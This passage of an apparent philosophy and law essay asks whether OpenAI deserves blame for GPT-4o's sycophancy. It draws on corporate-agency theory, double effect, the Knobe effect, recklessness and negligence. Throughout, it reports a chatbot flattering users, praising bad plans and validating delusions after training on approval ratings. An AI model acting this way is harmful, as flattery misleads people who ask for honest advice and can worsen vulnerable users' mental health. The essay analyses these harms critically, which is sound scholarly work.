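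Finally, Björnsson and Hess turn to guilt, since many followers of Strawson think that only an agent capable of guilt is a proper target of blame. In their example, a competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, its board votes to accept responsibility, and it reprimands managers, hires a consultant and starts an expensive clean-up. Its staff gradually become more careful. Acme may do all this because it has a policy of making amends for harm, without first calculating how an apology would affect its image. No employee has to feel guilty, or even believe that Acme did anything wrong. Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme has the "moral equivalent" of guilt.

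Björnsson and Hess conclude only that if companies can have beliefs and desires of their own, they can also have what guilt contributes to responsibility. A reader who thinks that talk of a company's beliefs is only a figure of speech can reject the whole argument. Björnsson and Hess also assume that real companies work roughly as Acme does, which is plausible for a company with written policies, launch procedures and review teams, but less so for a small firm where everybody does what the founder says.

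The charge of disregard needs only the steps that come before guilt. A chatbot company's view of its users would consist of the rules it follows when it launches a model, the numbers it tracks, the behaviour it rewards in its staff and its usual response to warnings. At OpenAI in early 2025, a bad result on certain safety tests could stop a launch, while a tester's unease was only something for managers to weigh. The company tracked how often people returned. Some staff had warned against relying too much on users' preferences, but engineers carried on because the resulting models were popular. A newly hired manager would have inherited these arrangements.

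### Reading a state of mind from a system

To decide what a company intended, courts have traditionally looked for a senior individual whose state of mind could count as the company's. Elise Bant, a professor of law at the University of Western Australia, proposed an alternative called systems intentionality in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022). On this account, a company's state of mind consists in the systems, policies and practices through which it acts. The account is useful here because an outsider can use it to decide what to examine.

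Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains the idea with a cook. Someone who follows a recipe and produces a cake evidently meant to bake one, even if a food processor did the mixing or a distracted helper beat the eggs. If the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes, he may be able to show that something went wrong, such as a relative sabotaging the mixture. But if he keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, the natural conclusion is that he wants pancakes.

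Bant concludes that a company always intends its system of conduct in a general sense, because systems exist for a purpose, but may not intend a particular result. Bant would have courts presume that a company knows the features its system needs to work, and require the company to prove any accident or mistake. What the company does every day is better evidence than its written policies, and a step it leaves out can be as revealing as one it includes. Failing to correct a known error strengthens the inference that the company meant what happened.

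Bant's account also covers software. She argues that an automated tool is not an agent with responsibilities of its own, so the company that adopts it is responsible. She also argues that the tool's default settings and parameters reveal the company's choices. The weights on a chatbot's reward signals are parameters of this kind. On her view, they would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the sentence in its Model Spec that forbids flattery.

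The comparison with recipes is imperfect, because a recipe lists the steps that lead to pancakes, whereas a reward signal only scores a response after the model has produced it, and the model may learn ways of scoring well that nobody had thought of. A developer who adds thumbs-up ratings to the reward knows that she is rewarding approval, but she may not know that the model will get it through flattery. So the launch in April 2025 is evidence that OpenAI meant to produce a model that users liked, but only weak evidence that it meant to produce one that flattered them. Once users had complained, OpenAI knew what its methods could produce, so Bant's rule about uncorrected errors applies much more strongly from then on.

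The High Court of Australia had an opportunity to consider her approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned a college whose students paid with government loans. The college changed its enrolment process and removed safeguards against a known risk that people would enrol without realising it, or without being suited to the course, and remain enrolled until the college could claim their fees. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the judges unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* adds that they reached this finding without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to be harmed.

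The judges agreed on the result, but they did not all adopt Bant's theory. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024), written for a general audience just after the ruling, Bant reported that the High Court had found that corporations think and act through their systems, policies and practices. In a later article she writes more carefully that two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately endorsed reasoning consistent with her model, that two others arguably agreed with Gordon, and that the endorsement was necessarily partial because the court decided only the issues before it. Cheong similarly writes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that Gordon adopted the approach, Steward and Beech-Jones supported the relevant reasoning, and Edelman developed a related approach of his own.

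Edelman also wrote of systems that a company's senior people had authorised. Bant worries that a rule limited to such systems would let a company avoid responsibility by claiming that its executives did not know about a long-standing practice. OpenAI's use of feedback would probably qualify with or without that limit, because the company openly describes it as part of training and launch decisions.

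The college's conduct is also clearer evidence of disregard than anything OpenAI did in April 2025. The college removed safeguards against a known risk, whereas OpenAI had never had a launch test for sycophancy. Removing a safeguard requires someone to decide that users can do without it, but a safeguard may be missing only because nobody had got round to building it.

### What the company gives up

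It is hard to tell whether a company has regard for its users when approval and users' reasons favour the same response. If people like accurate answers, a company that wants only approval will still train for accuracy, much as Klenk's politician offers good arguments because they win votes. The difference appears only when honesty would lose approval, so one can test a company by finding cases where it knew that approval and its users' reasons favoured different responses, and checking which it followed.

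The weight on approval in the earlier example determines how much approval the developer will give up for accuracy. At a weight of 0.5, she gives up some approval so that the man with the shop hears about his rent. At a weight of 1.0, she gives up the accuracy. Regard for users' reasons is also a matter of degree, and a company might give up a little approval for honesty but refuse to give up a lot. OpenAI has not published its weights, so outsiders have to judge it by larger decisions.

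A company's decisions show whether it disregards its users' reasons only if three conditions hold. The company must have noticed a conflict between winning users' approval and serving them, since a person who overlooks a reason has not decided against it. It must also have had an option that served users better but won less approval. And it must not have chosen the option that was better for profit or publicity anyway, because a company with no regard for users would have made the same choice.

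The April 2025 launch meets these conditions only in part. OpenAI launched the version that users liked despite its own testers' doubts. But by the company's account those doubts were vague and the test results were good, so people who sincerely wanted to help users might have trusted the results. The launch would be strong evidence of disregard if the disputed messages in the Slack channel show that testers called this version sycophantic and that whoever approved the launch had read them, because the conflict would then have been plain.

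OpenAI's launch process is stronger evidence for this view than the decision itself. The company could measure what users liked with some precision, but it had no test for the flattery that its own rules prohibited, and companies generally build ways to measure what they care about. However, OpenAI was already paying researchers to study emotional reliance, which a wholly indifferent company would have had little reason to do.

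The rollback doesn't show that OpenAI cared about more than approval. OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though it had done well in A/B tests, but by then users were mocking it in public. Keeping it would have lost the company approval, so a company that cared only about approval would have withdrawn it too. The decision to go back to the late-March version, one of the updates that Altman had criticised, is also hard to interpret. OpenAI kept that version for its technical improvements, which help users as well, so it was trading one of its users' interests against another rather than trading their interests for approval.

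After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good. This is better evidence of regard for users' reasons, since keeping the promise will sometimes mean giving up a model that users prefer. A single documented case of OpenAI doing so would be strong evidence of regard, while a documented case of it launching a popular model that had failed the sycophancy test would be strong evidence of disregard.

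The growth targets are the closest thing to a proper test of this view. If employees have reported Turley's October 2025 message accurately, the company recognised that a version it considered safer was less popular with users. It did not make GPT-4o the default again. But Turley also pointed staff to a target for daily users in that message, and in December Altman asked for better use of the kind of signal that had made GPT-4o popular. OpenAI was trying to win back approval while keeping the safety it had gained. Whether it managed both depends on how it filtered and weighted the signals, which it has not disclosed.

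OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 tells us little about whether the company disregards its users' reasons. The officials who reportedly worried about the model's harms gave a reason for retiring it that concerned users, but traffic was already falling, so the company did not have to give up much.

The result is mixed because the clearest decisions in users' favour also required little sacrifice or helped the company's reputation, while the clearest decisions in favour of approval came when the conflict was uncertain or the company believed it could avoid it. This public record does not support a charge of what Klenk called "utter disregard". It fits a company that gives its users' reasons some weight and repeatedly returns to approval once the immediate trouble has passed, but it also fits one that responds mainly to bad publicity.

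### Anger and remorse

Even a clear result would not satisfy philosophers who doubt that anyone can sensibly blame a company. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans at the time, recalls that people were furious with BP but could not find a target for their anger. Many boycotted petrol stations that carried BP's name, but BP had sold the stations years earlier, so the boycott hurt their independent owners.

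Shoemaker thinks this confusion has a philosophical explanation. Angry blame ends in forgiveness, so whatever earns forgiveness must be what the blamer was demanding. In psychological studies, apologies, compensation and promises to change all make forgiveness more likely, but sincere remorse predicts it best. Shoemaker describes remorse as a painful recognition of what one did, seen from the victim's perspective. A company can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot take up anybody's perspective or feel pain at what it did. On Shoemaker's account, angry blame is a demand for remorse, so it makes no sense to direct it at a company.

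Björnsson and Hess anticipated an objection about feelings. They hold that feelings of guilt matter to responsibility because of what they do, such as keeping a person's attention on the wrong and moving her to put it right, and that a company can achieve the same things through policies and staff. A company that changes its values also has to disrupt plans and habits it built on the old ones, which it has reason to want to avoid, and they treat this as a counterpart to the pain of guilt.

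Shoemaker replies that remorse matters beyond improving behaviour, because the victim wants the wrongdoer to see what happened to him. This seems right as far as anger and forgiveness are concerned. A man who opened a shop because a chatbot flattered him, and lost his savings, might be glad to hear that the developer had revised its training. He would still lack what he would get from a friend who had carelessly encouraged him and now understood what he had lost.

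Yet most of the charge is consistent with Shoemaker's conclusion. He distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. An agent is answerable if others can properly ask why it acted as it did and criticise the judgement behind its answer. It is accountable if it is a fit target of anger, which requires that it be capable of empathy. He holds that companies are answerable but not accountable, and that people can rightly protest against what companies do, because a protest demands only a change in conduct. OpenAI can say why it gave users' approval the weight it did, and its answer may be bad.

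Shoemaker places regard for other people under accountability, so in his terms a company can misjudge how much its users' reasons matter but cannot, strictly speaking, disregard the users themselves. Anyone who accepts this should restate the charge as a criticism of the company's priorities, without the resentment that Strawson's victim feels. The same evidence would count for and against the restated charge.

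Shoemaker is less convincing about sincerity. He considers whether BP meant its apology, and says that when the wrong is purely the company's own, there is nothing further to find out, because the company has no emotions for the apology to match or misrepresent. But internal records might show that a company apologised because it has a standing commitment to make amends, or that it did so after a consultant predicted that an apology would calm investors. Björnsson and Hess draw the same distinction when they say that Acme's response to the polluted river need not be strategic.

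Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than the painful feeling. He suggests that a company could come close to remorse by committing in advance to an automatic response to its own wrongs, one damaging enough to its short-term interests to convince outsiders that it is sincere. A chatbot company might commit to withdrawing any model that failed an independent test for flattery, even if it lost daily users as a result. OpenAI's promise about blocking launches is a step in this direction, although the company decides what its tests measure and can change the rule.

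### An apology from Mitsubishi

LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, uses a real apology to examine the same difficulty. During the Second World War, a Mitsubishi company made American prisoners of war work in a copper mine in appalling conditions. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered former prisoners a general apology, and many of them turned their backs and walked out. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met one survivor, James Murphy, in private. They apologised for specific mistreatment, including the lack of food, water and medical care, and bowed to him from the waist. Murphy said afterwards that he had not expected so much feeling.

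LeBar argues that the feeling satisfied Murphy, and that it belonged to seven human beings. It is hard to believe that a statement issued through Mitsubishi's usual channels would have satisfied him. LeBar therefore doubts that policies and procedures can substitute for human emotion in such an exchange. He does not conclude that companies lie outside morality, and he still hopes to explain how they could have the attitudes that membership of a moral community requires. He objects that Björnsson and Hess have not yet explained this.

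The case is good evidence about what makes an apology succeed, and also that people treat a wrong as the company's own. LeBar himself finds it natural to suppose that Mitsubishi is a responsible agent, since both sides plainly took the wrong to be Mitsubishi's and only a responsible agent can commit a moral wrong. He warns against accepting this too quickly, but the details of the case favour it. The seven executives are very unlikely to have run a mine seventy years earlier. If blame belonged only to individuals, they would have had nothing to apologise for, and Murphy would have had no reason to travel to Los Angeles to hear them. He seems to have accepted that Mitsubishi had wronged him and that people had to speak for it. A company may need people to express remorse even if those people did not commit the wrong.

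Another version of the objection is that if caring is a feeling, a company cannot care about its users, so it seems unfair to complain that it doesn't. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen raised a worry of this kind, and Björnsson and Hess answer it by listing what caring must involve to matter to responsibility. The agent must recognise whose interests are at stake, respond to them for more than strategic reasons, and re-examine its priorities when it finds that it has responded badly.

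OpenAI plainly has the first ability, since it has studied its users' well-being and estimated how many show signs of psychosis or mania. It has shown some of the third by publishing a review of its failure and changing its launch process. The test leaves it uncertain whether OpenAI responds to users' interests for more than strategic reasons, but nothing about the nature of companies prevents it from doing so. So the demand for feeling does not exempt OpenAI, as long as disregard means giving users' reasons too little weight. Its research on users makes an exemption harder to claim, because it shows that the company can notice their interests when it chooses to.

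### Dividing blame between a company and its managers

Some critics would rather blame the people in charge who approved the April launch and set the growth target. Talking about the company's attitude could help those people avoid blame. It could also be unfair to the many employees who had no influence over either decision.

Björnsson and Hess accept that managers can be to blame but deny that this clears the company. When one person hires another to do something wrong, both are responsible. They also deny that responsibility must lie with management instead of the company because a complaint reaches the company only once senior management has taken it in. A complaint reaches a human being only once certain parts of her mind have taken it in, and nobody concludes that those parts are to blame instead of her.

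The second reply is weaker than the first because managers, unlike the parts of a person's mind, are people who could have refused. But not much depends on this reply, because holding one party responsible does not leave less responsibility for the others. Sparke Helmore reports that the judges in *Productivity Partners* found the college liable for its conduct and its chief executive liable as an accessory. Ashurst explains that an individual can be liable as an accessory if he was aware of the essential matters that made up the company's conduct. A legal rule cannot prove a moral claim, but this one shows that blaming a company need not protect its managers.

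Blaming the company adds most when different managers would have made the same decision. If an executive had overruled OpenAI's normal procedures to release the April update, she would be largely at fault, and the company would share the blame for giving her that power. If the procedures favoured whatever users liked, any ordinary manager who followed them would probably have released it too. By OpenAI's account, staff weighed good numbers against vague doubts and went with the numbers, which is closer to the second case.

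OpenAI repeatedly relied on return visits and users' preferences between 2023 and the end of 2025. This looks like a settled practice, but it is harder to say whether it would survive a change of leadership. Altman was chief executive in each of those years, so the pattern might reflect his priorities as much as the company's. To separate the two, outsiders would need to know more, starting with who approved the April launch and whether anyone below Altman could have stopped it.

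## The view that the company foresaw the harm and accepted it

A company can deserve serious blame for a single decision, even if its general attitude to its users is unknown. Suppose a developer who has always looked after her users raises the weight on approval to 1.0 just before a launch. She knows the model will praise bad business plans, and she is sorry, but she wants the launch to go well. On this view, she is to blame because she knew what her choice would do to people like the man with the shop and had no good enough reason to let it happen.

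Strawson's followers may answer that anyone who accepts such a harm already shows too little regard for its victims. Critics would then often blame the same people on either view, but they would need different evidence. A critic has to look for disregard in a company's procedures and trade-offs over some time, but to show that the company accepted a foreseen harm, she has to find out what the people behind one decision expected to happen and what they hoped to gain.

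### Means and side effects

Philosophers who think it less bad to foresee a harm than to intend it often appeal to the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who thought a man may kill an attacker if he means only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In a modern example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot but may permit the second, because only the first needs the deaths for his plan to work.

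The traditional doctrine of double effect permits an act with a bad effect only if it meets four conditions. The act must be acceptable in itself, the agent must not aim at the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good effect must be important enough to justify accepting the bad one. Plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argues that the agent must take on some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm.

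Whether flattery is a means of raising approval or a side effect depends on why users approve. In the shop example, replacing the honest answer with the flattering one raises the approval score from 0.4 to 0.9, and the praise accounts for the whole increase. But a new model may also please people because it writes more clearly or remembers what they said last week, and any flattery may add little. A developer could find out by removing the flattery and measuring how much of the approval is left. If approval had risen by ten points and eight remained, flattery would have been mostly a side effect. If only one remained, it would have been the main way the company got its result. (These figures are invented.)

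Training may raise approval in a way the developer did not plan. She cannot have chosen flattery as her means if she did not know that users were responding to it. OpenAI's teams traced the April 2025 failure to the weight they had given to exchanges users liked, but only after they had launched the update. Flattery probably helped the update win its A/B tests without being part of anybody's plan. The rule against achieving good by means of bad still condemns the update if read literally, but its purpose is to stop people from using harms, and a company is not using a harm if it doesn't know that the harm is helping it.

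The company could also say that it intended only to please the man with the shop, since it gained nothing when he signed the lease and lost his savings. This defence raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes a common worry about double effect, that an apparently intended harm often turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. Pleasing people is a good example of such a neutral effect.

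Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine handles this case better. He asks whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something for her own purposes, and whether that involvement contributed to their harm. The harm need not be useful to her. A company that trains on approval wants its users to be pleased, and someone who acts on false praise is harmed through the reaction the company wanted. Quinn would require a larger benefit to justify the training than if the same harm had come about indirectly, though he would not conclude that the training was therefore forbidden.

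When OpenAI returned to the late-March version of GPT-4o, the flattery was closer to a pure side effect, because the company wanted that version's technical improvements, and a model can solve equations without flattering anyone. Under the doctrine, whether the decision was permissible depends on whether those gains justified the flattery and how hard OpenAI tried to reduce it. Calling the flattery a side effect doesn't settle either point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor could not justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying she aimed only to relieve the pain.

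### The chairman who did not care

Ordinary people do not always separate intended harms from foreseen ones. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park, giving each one of two stories at random. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about helping it either.

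Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap with 42 people who read about a lieutenant who sent soldiers up a hill and didn't care whether this moved them into or out of the enemy's line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

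The result has held up well. FORRT's atlas of replications lists two successful replications of *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* from 2018, one of which found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe did. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of the German population and found an even wider gap. The gap was wider among managers than among other people, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

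| Experiment | People | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

One attempt to replicate the Knobe effect failed. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave each of 416 Iranian students one of 16 scenarios, with 26 students per scenario. Groups of that size should reveal a gap as wide as Knobe's, so the scenarios or the students probably explain the different result.

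Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Knobe thinks that moral judgements shape how people use the word "intentionally". He later proposed that people compare an agent's attitude with the one they expect of him. They expect a chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment, so an indifferent chairman already seems to lean towards harming it. Adams and Steadman accept Knobe's findings about ordinary language, as Knobe notes in a reply to them. But they suspect that people call the harm intentional to blame the chairman, because "he didn't do it intentionally" usually serves as an excuse. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) mention Edouard Machery's trade-off account, on which people see the harm as something the chairman knowingly accepted in exchange for profits, whereas he had to give up nothing for a benefit to the environment.

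If Machery is right, people call a harm intentional when someone knowingly accepted it to get something else, which is what this view condemns. If Adams and Steadman are right instead, people decide to blame the chairman before they describe what he did, so their descriptions cannot help to justify the blame.

The German survey contains more direct evidence. Of the 1,152 people who read about the harm, 110 denied that the chairman had caused it intentionally, but they still rated his blame at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. The others gave him an average of 5.3. People therefore seem to blame someone for a harm he only foresaw, though less than for one they think he intended.

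These experiments suggest how the public, or a jury, might describe a chatbot company, but they can't show that the company is guilty. Knobe himself warns that a side effect might be unintentional even if most people call it intentional. The chairman in his experiment also knows that the harm will follow and says he doesn't care. OpenAI's managers said nothing like that about their users, and before the April launch they had both doubts and good test results, so they weren't certain that harm would follow.

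### Recklessness

Criminal law defines when a person is at fault for accepting a risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, as the UMKC School of Law reproduces it, knowledge requires awareness that one's conduct is practically certain to cause a result, while recklessness requires only the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Moral blame does not depend on a criminal code, but a critic of OpenAI would have to show each part of the definition of recklessness.

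Recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, so a manager who never thought about flattery was not reckless about it, even if the risk was obvious to her colleagues. Before the April launch, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in general, but it is disputed how clearly anyone had found it in that version. By December 2025, Altman reportedly believed the company had mitigated the worst effects of training on user signals. If he sincerely thought little risk remained, he was not consciously disregarding a substantial one, even if he was wrong.

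There is no fixed number at which a risk becomes substantial, and the scale of chatbots makes the judgment harder. With so many users, some harm is predictable, but that doesn't show that the company was wrong to accept it. If flattery caused a serious breakdown in one user in a million (an invented rate), ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include 800 such people. A critic could then argue that the company knew it was practically certain to cause grave harm, which is worse than recklessness. But the same reasoning would condemn everyone who sells cars or ladders, because they can also be sure that some customers will get hurt.

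Whether accepting a foreseen risk is reckless depends on whether the risk was justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* explains that someone may create even a substantial risk without being reckless if she serves a proper purpose, as a surgeon may. OpenAI's April update had proper purposes, such as improving the chatbot's memory. But OpenAI could have made the same improvements after waiting for a sycophancy test, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests was already under way. The company therefore has to justify the extra risk of launching that week instead of later, and it is hard to think of a benefit to users that could not have waited.

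Under Oregon's definition, disregarding a risk is reckless only if it is a gross deviation from the standard of care, so minor misjudgements do not count (Oregon Department of Justice, *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts found it astounding that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Their reaction suggests that the lapse was more than minor.

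The months after the rollback fit the definition better than the launch does, because by then OpenAI clearly knew about the sycophancy and the emergency had passed. Critics would still have to show that the remaining risk was substantial, and OpenAI was working on the problem during those months.

### Knowledge spread across a company

In a large company, one team may know that users love a new model, another that it flatters them, and a third that the heaviest users tend to be doing badly. If the manager who approves the launch has heard only from the first team, it is unclear whether the company knew about the risk.

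American courts have sometimes added together what a company's different employees knew. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was legally required to report these withdrawals and did not. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew at work, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

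The appeals court called this instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their departments. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that managers could otherwise break the law safely by separating their staff into units so that no employee knew enough to be guilty.

Critics object that a company can have all the facts without having a guilty state of mind. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that her company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Between them they know that the certificate is false, yet neither has lied. In a 2010 civil fraud case, a federal appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge in this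 way to establish a guilty state of mind. In a later prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, the trial court allowed charges that relied on the conduct of employees as a group, but told the jury that it could find that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

Nyquist and her co-authors, who are lawyers at Covington & Burling, also argue that the bank's conviction did not really depend on adding up knowledge. According to testimony, a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report them because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted her of aiding the bank's failure to report, so its verdict against the bank is less likely to have depended on her alone. The judge had also allowed the jury to convict the bank for "flagrant organizational indifference", based on how it trained and checked its staff and how it responded to information.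 This basis for conviction, like Bant's approach, locates fault in how an organisation works.

Federal prosecutors are now more cautious about the doctrine. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division said in December 2025 that the division did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, though he acknowledged there might be exceptions.

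The critics' point applies to moral blame as well. Adding up what employees knew shows what a company could have realised, but the company accepted a harm only if it connected those facts and went ahead anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI "started to put the puzzle pieces together" when it had the MIT study, the April failure and reports of troubling conversations. Before then it may have had most of the evidence without seeing what it meant. One of its conclusions, which Altman posted on X, was that "there can be serious problems" for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states. After that, OpenAI could hardly claim that the knowledge was scattered among its staff.

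### When failing to test is wilful blindness

A company might also avoid knowledge on purpose. In *Global-Tech Appliances*, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court set two requirements for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the decision could affect every federal criminal case in which prosecutors must prove knowledge.

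Having no test for flattery does not meet this standard by itself, because wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid knowing. A manager who strongly suspected that a model was sycophantic would be wilfully blind if they cancelled a test to avoid confirming it, or told testers to stop writing down their doubts. Separating staff can also count. Nyquist and colleagues report that courts in civil fraud cases have accepted that a company might show deliberate indifference to the truth if its structure kept it from learning the relevant facts.

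No public evidence shows that OpenAI did any of this, and its work on sycophancy tests before the launch counts against the charge. The disputed Slack channel wouldn't support the charge either, because anyone who read a clear warning there knew about the problem rather than being blind to it.

In the bank's case, the appeals court thought the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. But the bank already had a legal duty to report them and plenty of information suggesting that the duty applied. A chatbot company that neglects a voluntary test has not ignored a comparable duty, so the case is a weak reason to apply a lower standard for indifference to it.

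### How specific foresight must be

The main difficulty for this view is that a company can foresee flattery without foreseeing the grave harms people most want to blame it for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and convinced a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. A manager who expected the model to praise silly business ideas may not have imagined harms like these.

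A company can accept a harm without foreseeing who will suffer it. A pilot who bombs a military target has accepted the resulting civilian deaths even though he doesn't know who will die. But the company must foresee more than that some user will come to some harm, since anyone who releases a product to hundreds of millions of people can foresee that. Krueger says that some harm was foreseen but doesn't specify which, and a model can give the kind of dangerous guidance she found in her own tests without flattering anyone.

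Critics can reasonably blame a company for accepting a harm only if it foresaw harm of the same general kind and roughly the same gravity. A developer who knew that her model would praise bad plans could foresee that some users would act on the praise and lose money, so the man with the shop can blame her for the loss of his savings. He would have a complaint even if he had lost nothing, because he asked for an honest opinion and she knowingly made him less likely to get one.

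A company accepted the risk of worsening delusions only if it also realised that some users were losing touch with reality and that agreeing with them could make them worse. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among those most vulnerable to constant validation. Studies suggest that such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population. OpenAI could have learned this by asking a psychiatrist, but that doesn't show that it foresaw the harm.

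It seems too harsh to hold everyone who knowingly misleads others responsible for whatever follows, though some people would. A man who politely praises a friend's bad poem has misled him, but he has not accepted the risk of a psychotic episode if he has no idea that his friend is ill.

By this standard, the case against OpenAI became more serious during 2025. The emails its leaders received in March showed that some users were having very strange conversations, but not necessarily that agreement was harming them. The April launch is therefore better evidence that OpenAI accepted the ordinary harms of flattery than that it accepted the risk of psychosis. By August it had much clearer warning of grave harm, but it also released GPT-5 that month, which pushed back more against delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that later helped compare the two models, said GPT-5 was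 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI's conduct is hardest to defend between April and August, when the milder sycophantic version was still the default and evidence of serious harm was accumulating. How much blame it deserves for those months depends on when its managers understood that evidence and whether they could have replaced the model sooner.

Requiring specific foresight also has the awkward effect of exposing companies that study their users closely, because they learn what they are risking and can then be accused of accepting it. OpenAI published the estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company that had never looked would have no such figure for critics to quote. Wilful blindness covers only companies that avoid the facts on purpose. A company that never thought to look has not knowingly accepted any risk, so it can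 be blamed only for failing to look.

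## The view that the company failed to take reasonable care

Failing to look for a danger is a typical form of negligence. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a man working on a roof who throws leftover materials over the edge without looking. If they hit a passer-by, he is at fault even though he meant no harm and never thought about the street below, because a careful roofer would have looked.

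Critics of chatbot companies have good reason to like this standard, because they would not have to show that OpenAI has a will of its own or that anyone there had connected the scattered warnings. They could compare what the company did with what a competent developer would have done. A company would pass if it took every sensible precaution, even if only for fear of lawsuits, and would fail if it didn't, however good its intentions.

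### What an injured user would have to prove

American courts divide negligence into duty, breach, causation and damage, as Mukherji explains in *The moral status of institutional negligence* (2025). The defendant must have had a duty to avoid causing the harm and breached it by taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would. The breach must have caused the harm, and someone could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. The victim must also have suffered actual damage.

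People ordinarily owe reasonable care to anyone they expose to a risk of physical harm, and how much care a product's developer should take depends partly on how people use the product. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Once a developer knows that people consult its model about their marriages and illnesses, it has to take more care than if they used the model only to write code.

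The standard is also higher for experts. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging a company against a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent specialist in the field. An ordinary person might not guess that thumbs-up ratings could teach a model to flatter, but a specialist in 2025 could draw on several years of research on the subject.

The man with the shop would have trouble proving damage. Mukherji notes that damage usually means physical harm to a person or their property, and that most states compensate emotional distress only if it produces physical symptoms. The man lost money, which courts are slower to compensate. A user whose delusions put him in hospital has suffered the kind of damage the law recognises, but it is less clear that the company could have foreseen it. So a negligence claim is weakest for the harm that a developer could most easily have predicted. A moral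 critic can ignore this restriction and count the man's lost savings like any other harm.

### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot that falsely accuses her of a crime has no such state of mind, so the company using it might avoid liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

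Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, suggest holding humans responsible for a program through either of two remedies that courts already use for people. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can set intention aside and require reasonable care from the people and companies that design, maintain and use the program.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts sometimes consider a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, an online threats case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear, because people unsure where the legal line lay might otherwise censor themselves. They argue that this reason for a lenient standard does not apply to today's programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

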